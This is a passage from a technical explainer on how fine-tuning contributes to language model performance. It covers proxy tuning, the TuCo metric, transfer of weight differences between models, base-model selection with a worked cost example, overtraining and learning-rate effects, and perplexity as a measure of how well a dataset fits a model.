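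Most of the apparent gain on MMLU is probably the kind of formatting gain that better score-based baselines would remove. The untuned Llama had to answer without examples and write out its reasoning, and it scored 27.8%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The same base model scored 66.8% with a different test procedure, in an experiment on weight differences described below.

### How much of the gap the difference closes

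In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) used the same formula, which they called proxy tuning, and compared the results with large models that had been tuned directly. For general instruction following, they took the difference between Llama 2 7B Chat and its base. For two specific tasks, they tuned each size of Llama 2 themselves, on 88,000 trivia questions for one and 7,500 GSM8K problems for the other.

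| Test | 7B tuned | 70B base | 70B base with 7B difference | 70B tuned | Gap closed from 70B base | Gap closed from 7B tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm (open-ended instructions), chat models | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% | 70% |
| GSM8K, chat models | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% | 31% |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice), chat models | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% | 27% |
| TriviaQA, task models | 55.8 | 45.2 | 62.7 | 63.1 | 98% | 95% |
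| GSM8K, task models | 40.6 | 9.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 | 76% | 49% |

Liu and colleagues report that proxy tuning closed 88% of the gap between the 70B base model and its chat version, averaged over five measures. Measuring from the untuned base makes the method look better than it is, because the base scored badly partly because it handled the prompts poorly, and even a small tuned model can fix that.

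The last column starts from the 7B tuned model instead and shows how much of the benefit of tuning a large model comes from the large base alone. For the chat models on GSM8K, that share is 31%. The other 69% appears only when the large model is itself tuned, so it is an interaction between the base and the tuning. Presumably the large model learns more than the small one from the same training.

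On TriviaQA, the larger base supplied 95% of the benefit, which fits the idea that factual knowledge depends mainly on the base model. But the 13B base supplied only 3% of the benefit on TriviaQA, compared with 32% on GSM8K. The division between facts and other abilities is therefore a tendency in these results, and its size varies a lot between bases.

On an open-ended version of TruthfulQA, the proxy-tuned 70B model gave true answers 92.3% of the time, compared with 85.8% for the real chat model, and was only slightly less informative. Liu and colleagues suggest that changing a model's weights can damage some of its knowledge, while changing only its output probabilities leaves that knowledge intact.

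They also measured which tokens the tuning affected most. In arithmetic solutions, the difference raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 on the left side of an equation and 0.056 on the right. They take this as a sign that tuning contributes more to planning a calculation than to recalling facts. One would also expect this gap because probabilities have a ceiling. Once the left side is written, only one result is correct, and a base model that can do the sum already gives it a high probability, which leaves little room for an increase.

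The clearest failure was in programming. Liu and colleagues took the difference between Llama 2 7B and CodeLlama-7B-Python, which had much more training on code. In three of four comparisons, a larger base with this difference added performed worse at programming than the small code model alone. With the 70B base, the combination solved 70.7% of HumanEval problems within ten attempts, compared with 68.9% for the small code model and 89.2% for a 70B code model. The researchers suggest that more general pretraining helps little once a model has specialised. Adding the difference may also count some skills twice, because the large base can already do part of what the small model had to learn.

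Long reasoning is another hard case, because the model has to keep checking and correcting itself over thousands of tokens. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) added the difference in logits between a 1.5B reasoning model and its base to the logits of Qwen2.5-32B. This raised the larger model's average score on six maths, science and programming tests from 35.0% to 42.5%.

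The method closed 45% of the gap to a 32B model tuned on 1,000 examples and 30% of the gap to one tuned on 800,000. Only the 30% figure helps separate the base model's contribution from that of tuning, because the model tuned on 800,000 examples and the small reasoning model had the same kind of tuning data, from the same developer. The 45% figure reflects changes in both model size and dataset. The method also worked across model families. On MATH-500, the same small Qwen pair raised the scores of Llama, OLMo and EXAONE models by up to 25.9 points.

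An analyst can also multiply the difference by a strength α before adding it. On TruthfulQA, Liu and colleagues found that answers became steadily more truthful as α rose from 0.2 to 2, but were most informative at 0.4. When the difference is added to another base model, α = 1 is a convention, and a different value may bring the result closer to fine-tuning that model directly.

### Following the tuning through the layers

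Two models can compute the same next-token probabilities in different ways. *TuCo*, by Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, measures the effect of tuning inside the network, using a metric called Tuning Contribution, also abbreviated TuCo.

Current language models are mostly transformers, which process text in a series of layers. Each token has a hidden state, a list of numbers that every layer reads and adds something to. The last token's final state determines the probabilities for the next token. For a given prompt, the algorithm does the following at each layer l:

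1. It takes the hidden state x_l that the tuned model has reached.
2. It runs the base model's layer on x_l. The output is the pretraining component, PTC_l.
3. It runs the tuned model's layer on the same x_l and subtracts PTC_l. The remainder is the fine-tuning component, FTC_l.
4. It adds both components to x_l, which gives the tuned model's next state, x_{l+1}.

After the last layer, the algorithm adds up each component over all the layers, for the last token only. The ratio is

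TuCo = ‖Σ FTC_l‖ / (‖Σ PTC_l‖ + ‖Σ FTC_l‖),

where ‖v‖ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v. The calculation takes about as long as running the model twice on the prompt.

In an example adapted from the paper's appendix, the base and tuned models each have two layers and a hidden state with one number, which starts at 0. The base model's first layer adds 1 and its second adds a copy of its input, so the hidden state goes from 0 to 1 to 2. The tuned model's first layer adds 2 and its second adds nothing, so its hidden state goes from 0 to 2 and stays there.

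| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned model's state before the layer | 0 | 2 | |
| Base layer's output (PTC) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Tuned layer's output | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Fine-tuning component (FTC) | 1 | −2 | −1 |

TuCo is 1 / (3 + 1) = 25%, although both models end at 2 and would give the same answer. *TuCo* describes this as an advantage, because the measure detects internal changes that a comparison of final states would miss. But it is a serious problem for reading TuCo as a share of performance, because the value is 25% even though the tuning doesn't change the output.

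Conversely, TuCo can be 0 even when tuning has changed the result. Suppose the tuned model's second layer adds 1 instead of nothing. The tuned model now ends at 3 and the base at 2, but the fine-tuning components are 1 and −1, which cancel, so TuCo is 0.

*TuCo* does prove a connection between the size of the components and the final states. Let β be the highest value that the ratio reaches after any layer, calculated over all the tokens in the prompt. Then

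‖x_tuned − x_base‖ ≤ L · M · (1 + B)^L · β / (1 − β),

where x_tuned and x_base are the two models' final states, L is the number of layers, M is the largest possible output of a base layer, and B limits how fast that output can change as the hidden state changes. If the fine-tuning component stays small enough at every layer, the two models must end in similar states.

The bound is far too loose to use as an estimate. With 32 layers and B = 1, the factor (1 + B)^L is about 4.3 billion. The bound also applies to β, not to TuCo, which uses only the ratio after the last layer. Nuti and his co-authors chose the last layer so that the shares for pretraining and fine-tuning would add up to 100%. But with that choice, a TuCo of 0 guarantees nothing about the output. In the second example, TuCo is 0 even though β is 50%.

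### What TuCo detects

The first experiment tested whether TuCo is higher, as it should be, for chats like those used in fine-tuning than for web page excerpts like those used in pretraining. It covered nine fine-tuned models with up to 13 billion parameters. The AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen chat has a higher TuCo than a randomly chosen excerpt (0.5 is chance), was between 0.89 and 1.0 for eight models and 0.63 for the ninth, a version of Gemma called Zephyr.

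TuCo also tends to be lower on prompts that attackers have designed to get around a model's safety training, especially when the attack succeeds.

These results show that TuCo varies sensibly between prompts, but not that a response with a TuCo of 20% owes a fifth of its quality to fine-tuning. Changing the component gives better evidence that it matters. *TuCo* multiplies FTC_l by a factor α at every layer, so that α = 1 gives the ordinary tuned model. It tries seven values of α between 0.75 and 1.25 and uses separate questions to choose the best one for each test.

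Choosing α to maximise agreement raised agreement by about 1.5 to 5 points on average, depending on the model, on 23 sets of yes-or-no questions about political, religious and moral views, personality and desires. In Llama 2 13B, raising α to 1.25 increased agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%.

On MMLU, choosing α separately for each of the 57 subjects raised average accuracy by 1.03 to 2.69 points, according to the main text. The detailed results show almost no change for Gemma 7B and Vicuna 13B, so that range can't cover all nine models. The gains are also hard to interpret as a contribution from tuning, because a large fine-tuning component is compatible with gains on either side of α = 1. A subject improves with α below 1 if the tuning was hurting it, and with α above 1 if more of the same change would have helped.

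### Moving the weights

The third way to isolate the tuning is to subtract the base's weights from the tuned model's:

Δ = θ_tuned − θ_base.

LoRA training produces the difference in weights directly, as the product cBA. Unlike the differences in outputs and hidden states, the difference in weights doesn't depend on a prompt.

The size of Δ is easy to calculate but is an even worse guide to performance than TuCo. Reordering the units inside a layer, along with their connections, can change many weights without changing any output. The direction of the change also matters. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) examined models trained on reasoning, some of which had been trained on the same solutions many times. In one further stage of training, a new LoRA adapter changed the weights by 0.40% in a model trained on repeated solutions and by 0.38% in one trained on each solution once.

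When the further training continued with the old adapter instead, the new changes were almost at right angles to those from the reasoning training. Their cosine was between −0.02 and −0.06, where −1 would be an exact reversal and 0 a right angle. Further training could therefore make a model worse at reasoning without simply undoing what it had learned. Two weight changes of the same size can have quite different effects, so we can't judge which matters more from percentages of weight change.

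Moving Δ to another base gives a more useful test. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, calculated the differences between the instruction-tuned and base versions of Llama 3.0 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. They then added each difference to the other base. With the two ordinary tuned models, this fills a two-by-two table for each test, and the Shapley values follow directly:

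| Test | 3.0 base, 3.0 difference | 3.0 base, 3.1 difference | 3.1 base, 3.0 difference | 3.1 base, 3.1 difference | Credit to newer base | Credit to newer difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 28.8 | 44.7 | 29.9 | 50.3 | 3.35 | 18.15 |
| MMLU | 64.9 | 70.0 | 65.1 | 72.9 | 1.55 | 6.45 |
| GSM8K | 81.1 | 82.8 | 79.8 | 86.5 | 1.20 | 4.20 |
| IFEval | 76.6 | 76.6 | 83.3 | 80.5 | 5.30 | −1.40 |
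| ARC Challenge | 82.4 | 83.0 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| GPQA | 31.5 | 25.9 | 32.6 | 31.3 | 3.25 | −3.45 |

Llama 3.1 Instruct scored 21.5 points higher than Llama 3.0 Instruct on MATH, and the newer fine-tuning difference accounts for 84% of that gain. The newer base accounts for all of the improvement on IFEval, which tests instruction following. Before tuning, the two bases scored within 2 points of each other on all six tests, so testing them alone would have missed the newer one's advantage in following instructions.

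The interaction is positive on five of the six tests, by between 0.3 and 5.0 points, so a base usually works better with its own difference than with the other one. Part of this may be a real benefit of combining the newer base with the newer training. But the two mixed models were never trained, and moving a difference to weights it wasn't made for may do some damage. The table can't separate these explanations. It also can't separate data from method, because the differences include every stage of Meta's post-training, not only SFT.

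Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues highlight GPQA, where adding the older difference to the newer base raised its score from 21.9% to 32.6%, 1.3 points above Llama 3.1 Instruct. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and the newer base probably scored lower because it had trouble with the format. The lead over the Instruct model is too small to mean much on a few hundred questions.

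### When the difference doesn't fit

The same researchers ran a cleaner experiment on OLMo 2 7B, whose developers have published checkpoints from its pretraining. They tuned five checkpoints separately on the same 220,000 maths examples, then added each checkpoint's difference to the others. The first three come from the main stage of pretraining. The last two come from a second stage with more maths and science. The table gives GSM8K scores:

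| Source of the difference | Source before tuning | Source after tuning | Final checkpoint with this difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 steps | 13.2 | 45.1 | 19.6 |
| 600,000 steps | 19.4 | 50.7 | 17.3 |
| 929,000 steps (end of first stage) | 24.4 | 60.4 | 70.3 |
| 6,000 steps into second stage | 64.5 | 75.7 | 77.1 |
| 12,000 steps into second stage (final) | 65.5 | 75.5 | 75.5 |

All five weight differences came from the same data, and each worked well on its own checkpoint. But the first, which raised its own checkpoint's score by 31.9 points, lowered the final checkpoint's score from 65.5% to 19.6%. A weight difference therefore reflects how one particular set of weights changed in response to the data, and it can't be assumed to have the same effect on other weights.

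Moving differences back to earlier checkpoints didn't work well either. The checkpoint at 929,000 steps scored 24.0% with the final checkpoint's difference added, compared with 60.4% after its own tuning. One likely reason is that the later checkpoints had already learned much of the maths in the second stage of pretraining, so their tuning had less to add. A poor fit between the weights could also explain the result.

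Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that stronger bases make better use of a moved difference, and that moving works best when the two sets of weights are close together, meaning that the model doesn't get much worse anywhere on the straight line between them. The second conclusion has more support than the first. The two strongest checkpoints were only 6,000 steps apart, whereas the first three were about 300,000 steps apart, so this experiment can't separate the effect of strength from that of closeness.

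Further tuning easily repaired the damage. With the first difference added, the final checkpoint scored 19.6%. Tuning it again raised the score to 78.6%, compared with 75.5% for ordinary tuning. The other three differences led to scores between 77.2% and 78.8%. The score right after moving a difference was a very poor predictor of the score after more training. Some of the small advantage over ordinary tuning may come from using the same examples twice, once through the difference and once directly.

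Several studies adjust the difference to fit a new base. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) realigns it to a newer version of the model without data or further training. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) handles models of different widths, whose weights have different dimensions. It measures how tuning changes each layer's outputs in one model, then finds weight changes that should have a matching effect in the other. The same effect can require quite different weight changes in two models, which is another reason not to judge tuning by the size of Δ.

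Adding the weight changes from fine-tuning one model to a closely related model often transfers the improvement. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct on about 16,700 Turkish examples and added the resulting change in weights to Llama 3.1 Instruct. Llama 3.1's score on a Turkish version of MMLU rose from 27.7% to 43.2%, the same score as the tuned Llama 3.0. The same procedure raised the score by 4.7 points for Malagasy but lowered it by 0.7 for Sinhala, where Llama 3.1 was already better than the tuned Llama 3.0.

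*Thinking at the Right Size* (2026) transferred the differences produced by distillation from one post-trained variant of Qwen3-4B to another. Distillation trains a student model to imitate another model. A difference from the "thinking" variant worked as well on other variants as distilling each of them directly. A difference from the "instruct" variant did slightly worse on tasks unlike those in training.

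*Enemray* (2026) goes in the other direction and moves the effect of extra pretraining. Its developers trained a base model on text in Hassaniya, a variety of Arabic, and added the weight difference to the instruction-tuned version of the same base:

θ_new = θ_instruct + 0.7 (θ_Hassaniya − θ_base).

They then fine-tuned the result on Hassaniya conversations. Since θ_instruct is itself the base plus a difference, the formula adds two differences to one base and gives the same result in either order. In real training, the order matters because each stage starts from the weights left by the previous one. The sum therefore only approximates training in sequence, and a developer also has to choose the factor, here 0.7.

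### From the tuning stage to the examples

All these comparisons require access to the right base model, but comparing outputs requires only its probabilities, while TuCo and weight differences require its weights. Emulation can work with little access. Liu and colleagues used it to steer GPT-3.5, whose weights are private. OpenAI's service gave them log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens, which was enough for multiple-choice questions about recent news. They trained Llama 2 7B on articles retrieved for those questions, then added the resulting change in its outputs to GPT-3.5's, which raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%.

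That experiment adds new tuning to GPT-3.5 but doesn't measure how much GPT-3.5's original tuning contributed. Measuring that would have required the probabilities from GPT-3.5's base model.

Even with the right base, the difference reflects all of the tuning. The Llama 2 chat models, for example, went through both SFT and reinforcement learning, and a difference in log-probabilities can't separate their effects. *TuCo* infers from Llama 2 13B's increased agreement with Christian beliefs that such beliefs are strongly represented in its fine-tuning data. That is possible, but the experiment only rescales what the model learned. Examples on other subjects or the reinforcement learning could have produced the same tendency.

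Influence functions address individual examples more directly, by estimating how a model's output would change if its training data included one more copy of a given example. *TuCo* points out that they take a lot of compute for large models, because they use second derivatives of the loss, and that they don't extend directly to models tuned with reinforcement learning. To find out what an entire dataset contributed, a developer can tune the same base model again without it, as Harada and colleagues did in some of their runs.

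## Choosing a base model to fine-tune

Tuning every available base model on the full dataset would show which one is best, but few developers can afford it. A cheaper procedure narrows the field in stages:

1. Score the untuned models with a few examples in the prompt, and drop those that are far behind or too expensive to run.
2. Tune each remaining model on small samples of the planned dataset, trying several learning rates for each.
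3. Fit a learning curve to each model's scores and extend it to the planned amount of data.
4. Convert the projected scores and the running costs into money, then tune the best two models on the full dataset before choosing.

Lin and colleagues, who proposed the rectified scaling law, define the problem similarly. The developer has to find the model that will have the lowest loss after fine-tuning on all of the data, but may use only a fraction γ of it to make the choice. A smaller γ reduces the compute needed for the search but makes the best model harder to identify.

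### An example with three models

In this invented example, a company wants a model to sort a million customer requests and plans to collect 16,000 training examples. It shortlists three models and fine-tunes each on 250, 1,000 and 4,000 examples.

| Base | Untuned | 250 examples | 1,000 examples | 4,000 examples | 16,000 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 66% | 68.5% | 71% | 73.5% |
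| B | 55% | 62% | 67% | 72% | 77% |
| C | 57% | 62% | 66% | 70% | 74% |

Each fourfold increase in data adds 2.5 points to A, 5 to B and 4 to C. The planned dataset is one more fourfold increase, which gives the projections in the last column. The dataset costs the same whichever base the company picks, and training is cheap enough to ignore. That leaves the cost of serving the model and of correcting its errors:

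| Base | Projected errors | Serving cost | Total at $0.10 per error | Total at $0.50 per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 265,000 | $4,000 | $30,500 | $136,500 |
| B | 230,000 | $8,000 | $31,000 | $123,000 |
| C | 260,000 | $2,000 | $28,000 | $132,000 |

Model A scored best before fine-tuning, but after fine-tuning on 16,000 examples it is never the right choice, because C makes fewer errors and costs less to serve. B makes 30,000 fewer errors than C but costs $6,000 more to serve, so B is the better choice if each error costs more than 20 cents.

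A would be the right choice with less data. With 1,000 examples and a cost of 10 cents per error, the total cost is $35,500 for A, $36,000 for C and $41,000 for B.

The company should therefore choose the base and the amount of data together. If an example costs 50 cents, going from 4,000 to 16,000 examples costs $6,000. For C, if each error costs 10 cents, the extra data prevents 40,000 errors worth $4,000, so the company should stop at 4,000 examples. For B, if each error costs 50 cents, the extra data prevents 50,000 errors worth $25,000, so the company should buy it.

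The projections are less certain than they look in the table. On a test of 1,000 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Extending the line one step beyond the data raises the standard error to about 2.3 points for each model and about 3.2 for the difference between two models. B's projected lead over A is 3.5 points, only slightly more than one standard error. Using the same questions for every model and averaging over seeds would reduce the error, but the company still needs to tune the two finalists on the full dataset.

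Spacing the sample sizes more widely also makes the projections more accurate. Runs on 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 examples would take more compute than runs on 250, 1,000 and 4,000, but the error of each projection would be 3.3 points instead of 2.3 because the sizes cover a narrower range.

### How far to trust the shortlist

The procedure fails if the shortlist leaves out the best model. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, measured how likely that is when all the candidates are the same size. They made 50 versions of a 1-billion-parameter model by continuing its pretraining with different objectives and text, then fine-tuned each version on three kinds of task. For each of the 1,225 pairs of versions, they checked whether a measurement taken before fine-tuning predicted which version would perform better afterwards.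 Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Measurement before tuning | Commonsense | Questions with retrieved documents | Questions from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Few-shot score on the same kind of task | 57% | 77% | 47% |
| Few-shot score on questions with retrieved documents | 70% | 77% | 70% |

Perplexity was worse than guessing, probably because some of the 50 versions were trained to predict the next token and others to fill in missing stretches of text. Next-token training gives a model better scores on ordinary perplexity, but training on filling in gaps seems to prepare it better for tuning. Perplexity may mislead less among public base models, since nearly all of them learn by predicting the next token. It did well in the train-before-test experiments described earlier, but those models also varied enormously in size.

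Surprisingly, a model's few-shot score on commonsense questions was a poor predictor of its score on such questions after tuning. Its few-shot score on questions with retrieved documents was a better predictor, so the test most similar to the target task may not be the best one for choosing a base model.

Zeng and colleagues also trained a classifier to combine five such measurements, which raised accuracy to between 73% and 75%. The classifier's accuracy was close to chance on the fifth of pairs with the most similar tuned scores, and about 90% on the fifth with the largest differences. The best model was always among the seven or eight it ranked highest. Since the classifier was trained on 30 of the versions and tested on the other 20, that shortlist probably kept more than a third of the candidates. Untuned scores can safely rule out clearly weak models, but a shortlist of two or three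 is too short.

### Predicting the result from the first 100 steps

A short trial run shows how a base model responds to a particular dataset, which tests of the base model alone cannot show. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses many small decision trees to predict the score of a planned fine-tuning run from 24 measurements. Fourteen describe the dataset, including its size, share of near-duplicates, variety of vocabulary and perplexity. The other ten come from 100 steps of training and include the starting loss, how quickly and smoothly the loss falls, the size of the gradients and how far the weights move.

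The main experiment used more than 1,300 LoRA runs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model. The runs differed in dataset and settings, and the predictor had to estimate each run's final score on MMLU. On 370 runs that it had not learned from, it did better than several simpler methods:

| Method | Root-mean-square error (points) | Predictions within 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line through the loss of the first 100 steps | 7.43 | 32.8% |
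| Perplexity of the data | 6.58 | 32.8% |
| How fast the loss falls in the first steps | 3.33 | 67.5% |
| ProxyLM (scores of smaller models on the same task) | 2.11 | 85.8% |
| TuneAhead | 1.47 | 95.1% |

Both kinds of measurement contributed. The error was 3.50 points with the dataset measurements alone and 3.38 with the trial run alone.

The runs varied so much that large differences were easy to find. The published fit statistics imply a standard deviation of about 17 points in the final scores, and only 44% of the runs scored above 50%. Much of the predictor's value is in spotting runs that will fail badly. A developer who wanted at least 55% on MMLU and trained only the runs predicted to reach it would train 36% of the runs, keep 94.5% of the successful ones, and use 58% less compute.

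Finding the best runs was harder. Only 2.9% of runs scored above 70%. The predictor selected 8.8% of runs, and just over a quarter of those scored above 70%.

Luo and colleagues trained new predictors for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-0.5B, using 400 and 450 runs with those models. The errors were larger, at 5.02 and 3.75 points, but still smaller than ProxyLM's 6.76 and 4.00. They did not test the predictor on bases it had never seen, and they warn that a substantially different base may need its own runs for calibration.

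That makes TuneAhead a poor way to choose between unfamiliar bases, since collecting hundreds of runs for each would take far more compute than tuning each candidate on the real data. It suits a company that tunes the same base repeatedly. The straight line through the first 100 steps also did poorly, which is a reason to build learning curves from finished runs on small samples, as in the example above, instead of from the start of one long run.

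### Why equally good bases tune differently

Two bases with the same untuned score can respond differently to the same data, possibly because one was pretrained for longer. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B on a set of assistant dialogues. The untuned model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After tuning, however, the 3-trillion checkpoint did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the 2.3-trillion checkpoint, and about 2% worse on ARC's science questions. They call this "catastrophic overtraining", though the differences are small.

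Their explanation is that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to any change in its weights. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, express the idea with an approximation:

L(θ + Δ) − L(θ) ≈ ½ ‖Δ‖² κ.

L is the loss on pretraining text, θ is the base model's weights, Δ is the change fine-tuning makes to them, and κ is the curvature of the loss in the direction of that change. A base with high curvature is called sharp. If κ doubles, the same change raises L by twice as much. Halving the size of the change cuts the increase in L to a quarter. In real tuning runs, the formula usually overestimated the increase.

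Springer and colleagues found no overtraining in OLMo-7B up to 3 trillion tokens. But that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for OLMo-1B, so the larger model may not have reached the point where more pretraining becomes harmful. The 801-30B-A3B checkpoints described earlier also kept giving better results after tuning as pretraining continued to 11.5 trillion tokens, or about 380 per parameter. Developers therefore have little reason to avoid a large base model just because its pretraining was long.

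Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, propose a different cause, learning rate decay. The rate normally falls during pretraining, so a later checkpoint has seen more tokens and also trained at a lower rate. The developers of Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B kept the rate constant until a final stage. In both models, sharpness stayed flat until the rate began to fall, then rose steeply. SmolLM3 checkpoints from exactly that point on also forgot much more during fine-tuning.

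This is good evidence that the learning rate matters, though Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that it is correlational. The learning rate probably isn't the whole explanation. Springer and colleagues also pretrained small models from scratch and lowered the rate to zero in every run, and the models trained on more tokens were still more sensitive. But longer runs spend more steps at low rates, so the effects of the learning rate and the amount of pretraining are hard to separate.

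Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested the learning rate directly. They pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, either lowering the rate in one of several standard ways or keeping it constant after a short warm-up. They then tuned every model on the same instruction data, with a separate search for the best tuning rate. In some experiments they added mid-training, a later stage of pretraining on selected text. The table shows how many points the constant-rate model was ahead of or behind the best model with a falling rate:

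| Pretraining | Size | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1B | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| Standard | 8B | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| With mid-training | 1B | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| With mid-training | 8B | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| 2 trillion tokens | 1B | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| 2 trillion tokens, then mid-training | 1B | −0.3 | +1.4 |

The constant-rate model was behind before tuning and ahead afterwards in all six comparisons. The gains are small, but the experiments agree, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Part of the reversal could come from the tests, since Yano and colleagues used mostly different ones before and after tuning. The evidence for a link to sharpness is weaker. Sharper models did worse after tuning across the seven 1B models in the first experiment, but the correlation was −0.71, and with so few models it would need to exceed about 0.75 in magnitude to be distinguishable from zero.

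Other pretraining choices have similar effects. Weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each training step, is usually set to 0.1. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained a 1B OLMo-2 model on 140 tokens per parameter with several weight decay values. A value of 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss, but 0.3 gave the best average performance after fine-tuning on six reasoning datasets.

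Watts and colleagues changed the training method for only the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo-2-1B's training, steering the weights towards flatter regions of the loss. The resulting base scored 42.9 before tuning, compared with 43.2 for the standard version. It then lost 22% to 35% less of its general ability than the standard version when tuned on three datasets, but did no better on a fourth, about music. They matched the two versions' loss on the tuning data, so the result shows how much general ability a model keeps, not how well it learns the new task. Forgetting matters less to a developer whose model does one narrow job, and results like Han and colleagues', which measure the tuned task itself, are more relevant.

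A developer who downloads a base model can't change how its makers trained it, but can choose a lower learning rate for fine-tuning. In experiments by Rofin and colleagues, models fine-tuned at lower rates kept more of their general ability at the same training loss. They advise using the lowest rate that doesn't hurt performance on the target task. The search in step 2 should therefore include low rates, and the developer should test general abilities as well as the target task if the product needs both.

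Measuring sharpness also takes little compute, because you only add random noise to the weights and see how much the predictions change. But sharpness can depend on how a network's weights are scaled, so the test is better for comparing checkpoints of one model than models from different developers.

### A small tuned model or a large untuned one

The candidates can also differ in size, and a large model may do well enough without tuning. Jansen (2026), in *What If Chain-of-Thought Is Not Enough?*, tuned five Qwen3.5 models to make decisions by listing the options, weighting the criteria and adding up scores. Another language model then compared the tuned and untuned models' answers to 100 questions. The table shows how often it preferred the tuned model:

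| Tuned model | Against untuned model of the same size | Against untuned 9B | Against untuned 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 98 | 31 | 12 |
| 2B | 87 | 62 | 35 |
| 4B | 82 | 81 | 49 |
| 9B | 79 | 79 | 53 |
| 27B | 61 | – | 61 |

The dash marks a comparison that Jansen did not make.

The tuned 4B model matched an untuned model nearly seven times its size. The advantage of tuning shrank from 98 preferences to 61 as the base got stronger. One reason may be that the untuned 27B model wrote the training data, so only the smaller models were learning from a stronger one. The preferences may also reflect layout more than good decisions. The tuned 0.8B model got all its calculations right on only 2 of the 100 questions, yet it won 98 comparisons with its own base.

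Tests with correct answers give firmer evidence. In *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), ConfliBERT, a tuned model with 110 million parameters, classified reports of political conflict better than untuned DeepSeek V3.2, which is about 6,200 times larger. The task has a fixed set of categories, so most of what the larger model learned in training doesn't help.

How much data a small model needs depends on the task. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026) compares a ready-made model for finding personal information with XLM-RoBERTa, a general model that needs tuning. On one synthetic dataset, the ready-made model had an F1 of 0.855, while XLM-RoBERTa scored 0.634 after tuning on 100 examples, 0.888 after 500 and 0.961 after the full set. On synthetic medical text, XLM-RoBERTa needed about 1,000 examples to outperform the ready-made model, and its F1 was only 0.013 higher after tuning on the full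 set.

The source of the training examples also matters. In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026), tuned models clearly performed best on the dataset with the most training texts (24,802). But models tuned on a different emotion dataset did clearly worse than systems with no tuning for the task.

*Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) made the broadest comparison. It took 46 test sets from published language-processing papers and replaced each paper's method with Jev, a general model that gives a probability for each possible answer. Without further training, Jev matched or beat the original method on 12 of the 46 test sets, but on only 4 of the 38 where that method had been trained on the paper's labelled data.

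The most common reason for falling short was a labelling rule that wasn't clear from the label's name. In one dataset, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote hate groups as well as for direct threats. They gave that label to 150 posts, and Jev gave it to 85. A smaller model trained on examples can learn a rule like this that a larger model can't guess. Writing the rules into the prompt helped by only 2.5 points, so models seem to learn more from examples than from the rules people think to write down.

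In 13 comparisons, Šuppa and Kopčan tuned other models on 500 labelled examples. Small models closed a median of 59% of the gap between untuned Jev and the paper's method, while a 27B model tuned with LoRA closed 97%. A small tuned model can therefore beat a general untuned one and still be the wrong base to tune if the developer can serve a larger one.

The cost comparison can also include a large untuned model, which needs no training data. Suppose one scores 74% on the invented company's requests and costs $12,000 per million requests to serve. Model C reaches the same score after fine-tuning on 16,000 examples, which cost $8,000 to collect, but it costs $10,000 less per million requests to serve. The untuned model is therefore cheaper overall only if the company serves fewer than 800,000 requests.

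## Building a dataset for a given base model

A dataset that helped one base model may do little for another. The second model may already do what the examples show, or the examples may be so far beyond its abilities that it picks up only their style. Researchers usually use perplexity to measure how well a dataset fits a base model.

### Perplexity and the size of the gain

For a response y with T tokens and a prompt x, perplexity is

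PPL = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)).

The sum, with its minus sign, is the loss that SFT reduces, so training on low-perplexity data starts from a low loss per token.

Suppose a response has three tokens and base A gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, A's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. If base B gives the same tokens probabilities of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, its perplexity is 8.

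Comparing bases by perplexity works only if they split text into the same tokens. A base that gives the response the same probability as base A, 1/64, but splits it into six tokens has a perplexity of 2, which differs from A's. Dividing the log probability by the number of characters instead of tokens avoids the problem.

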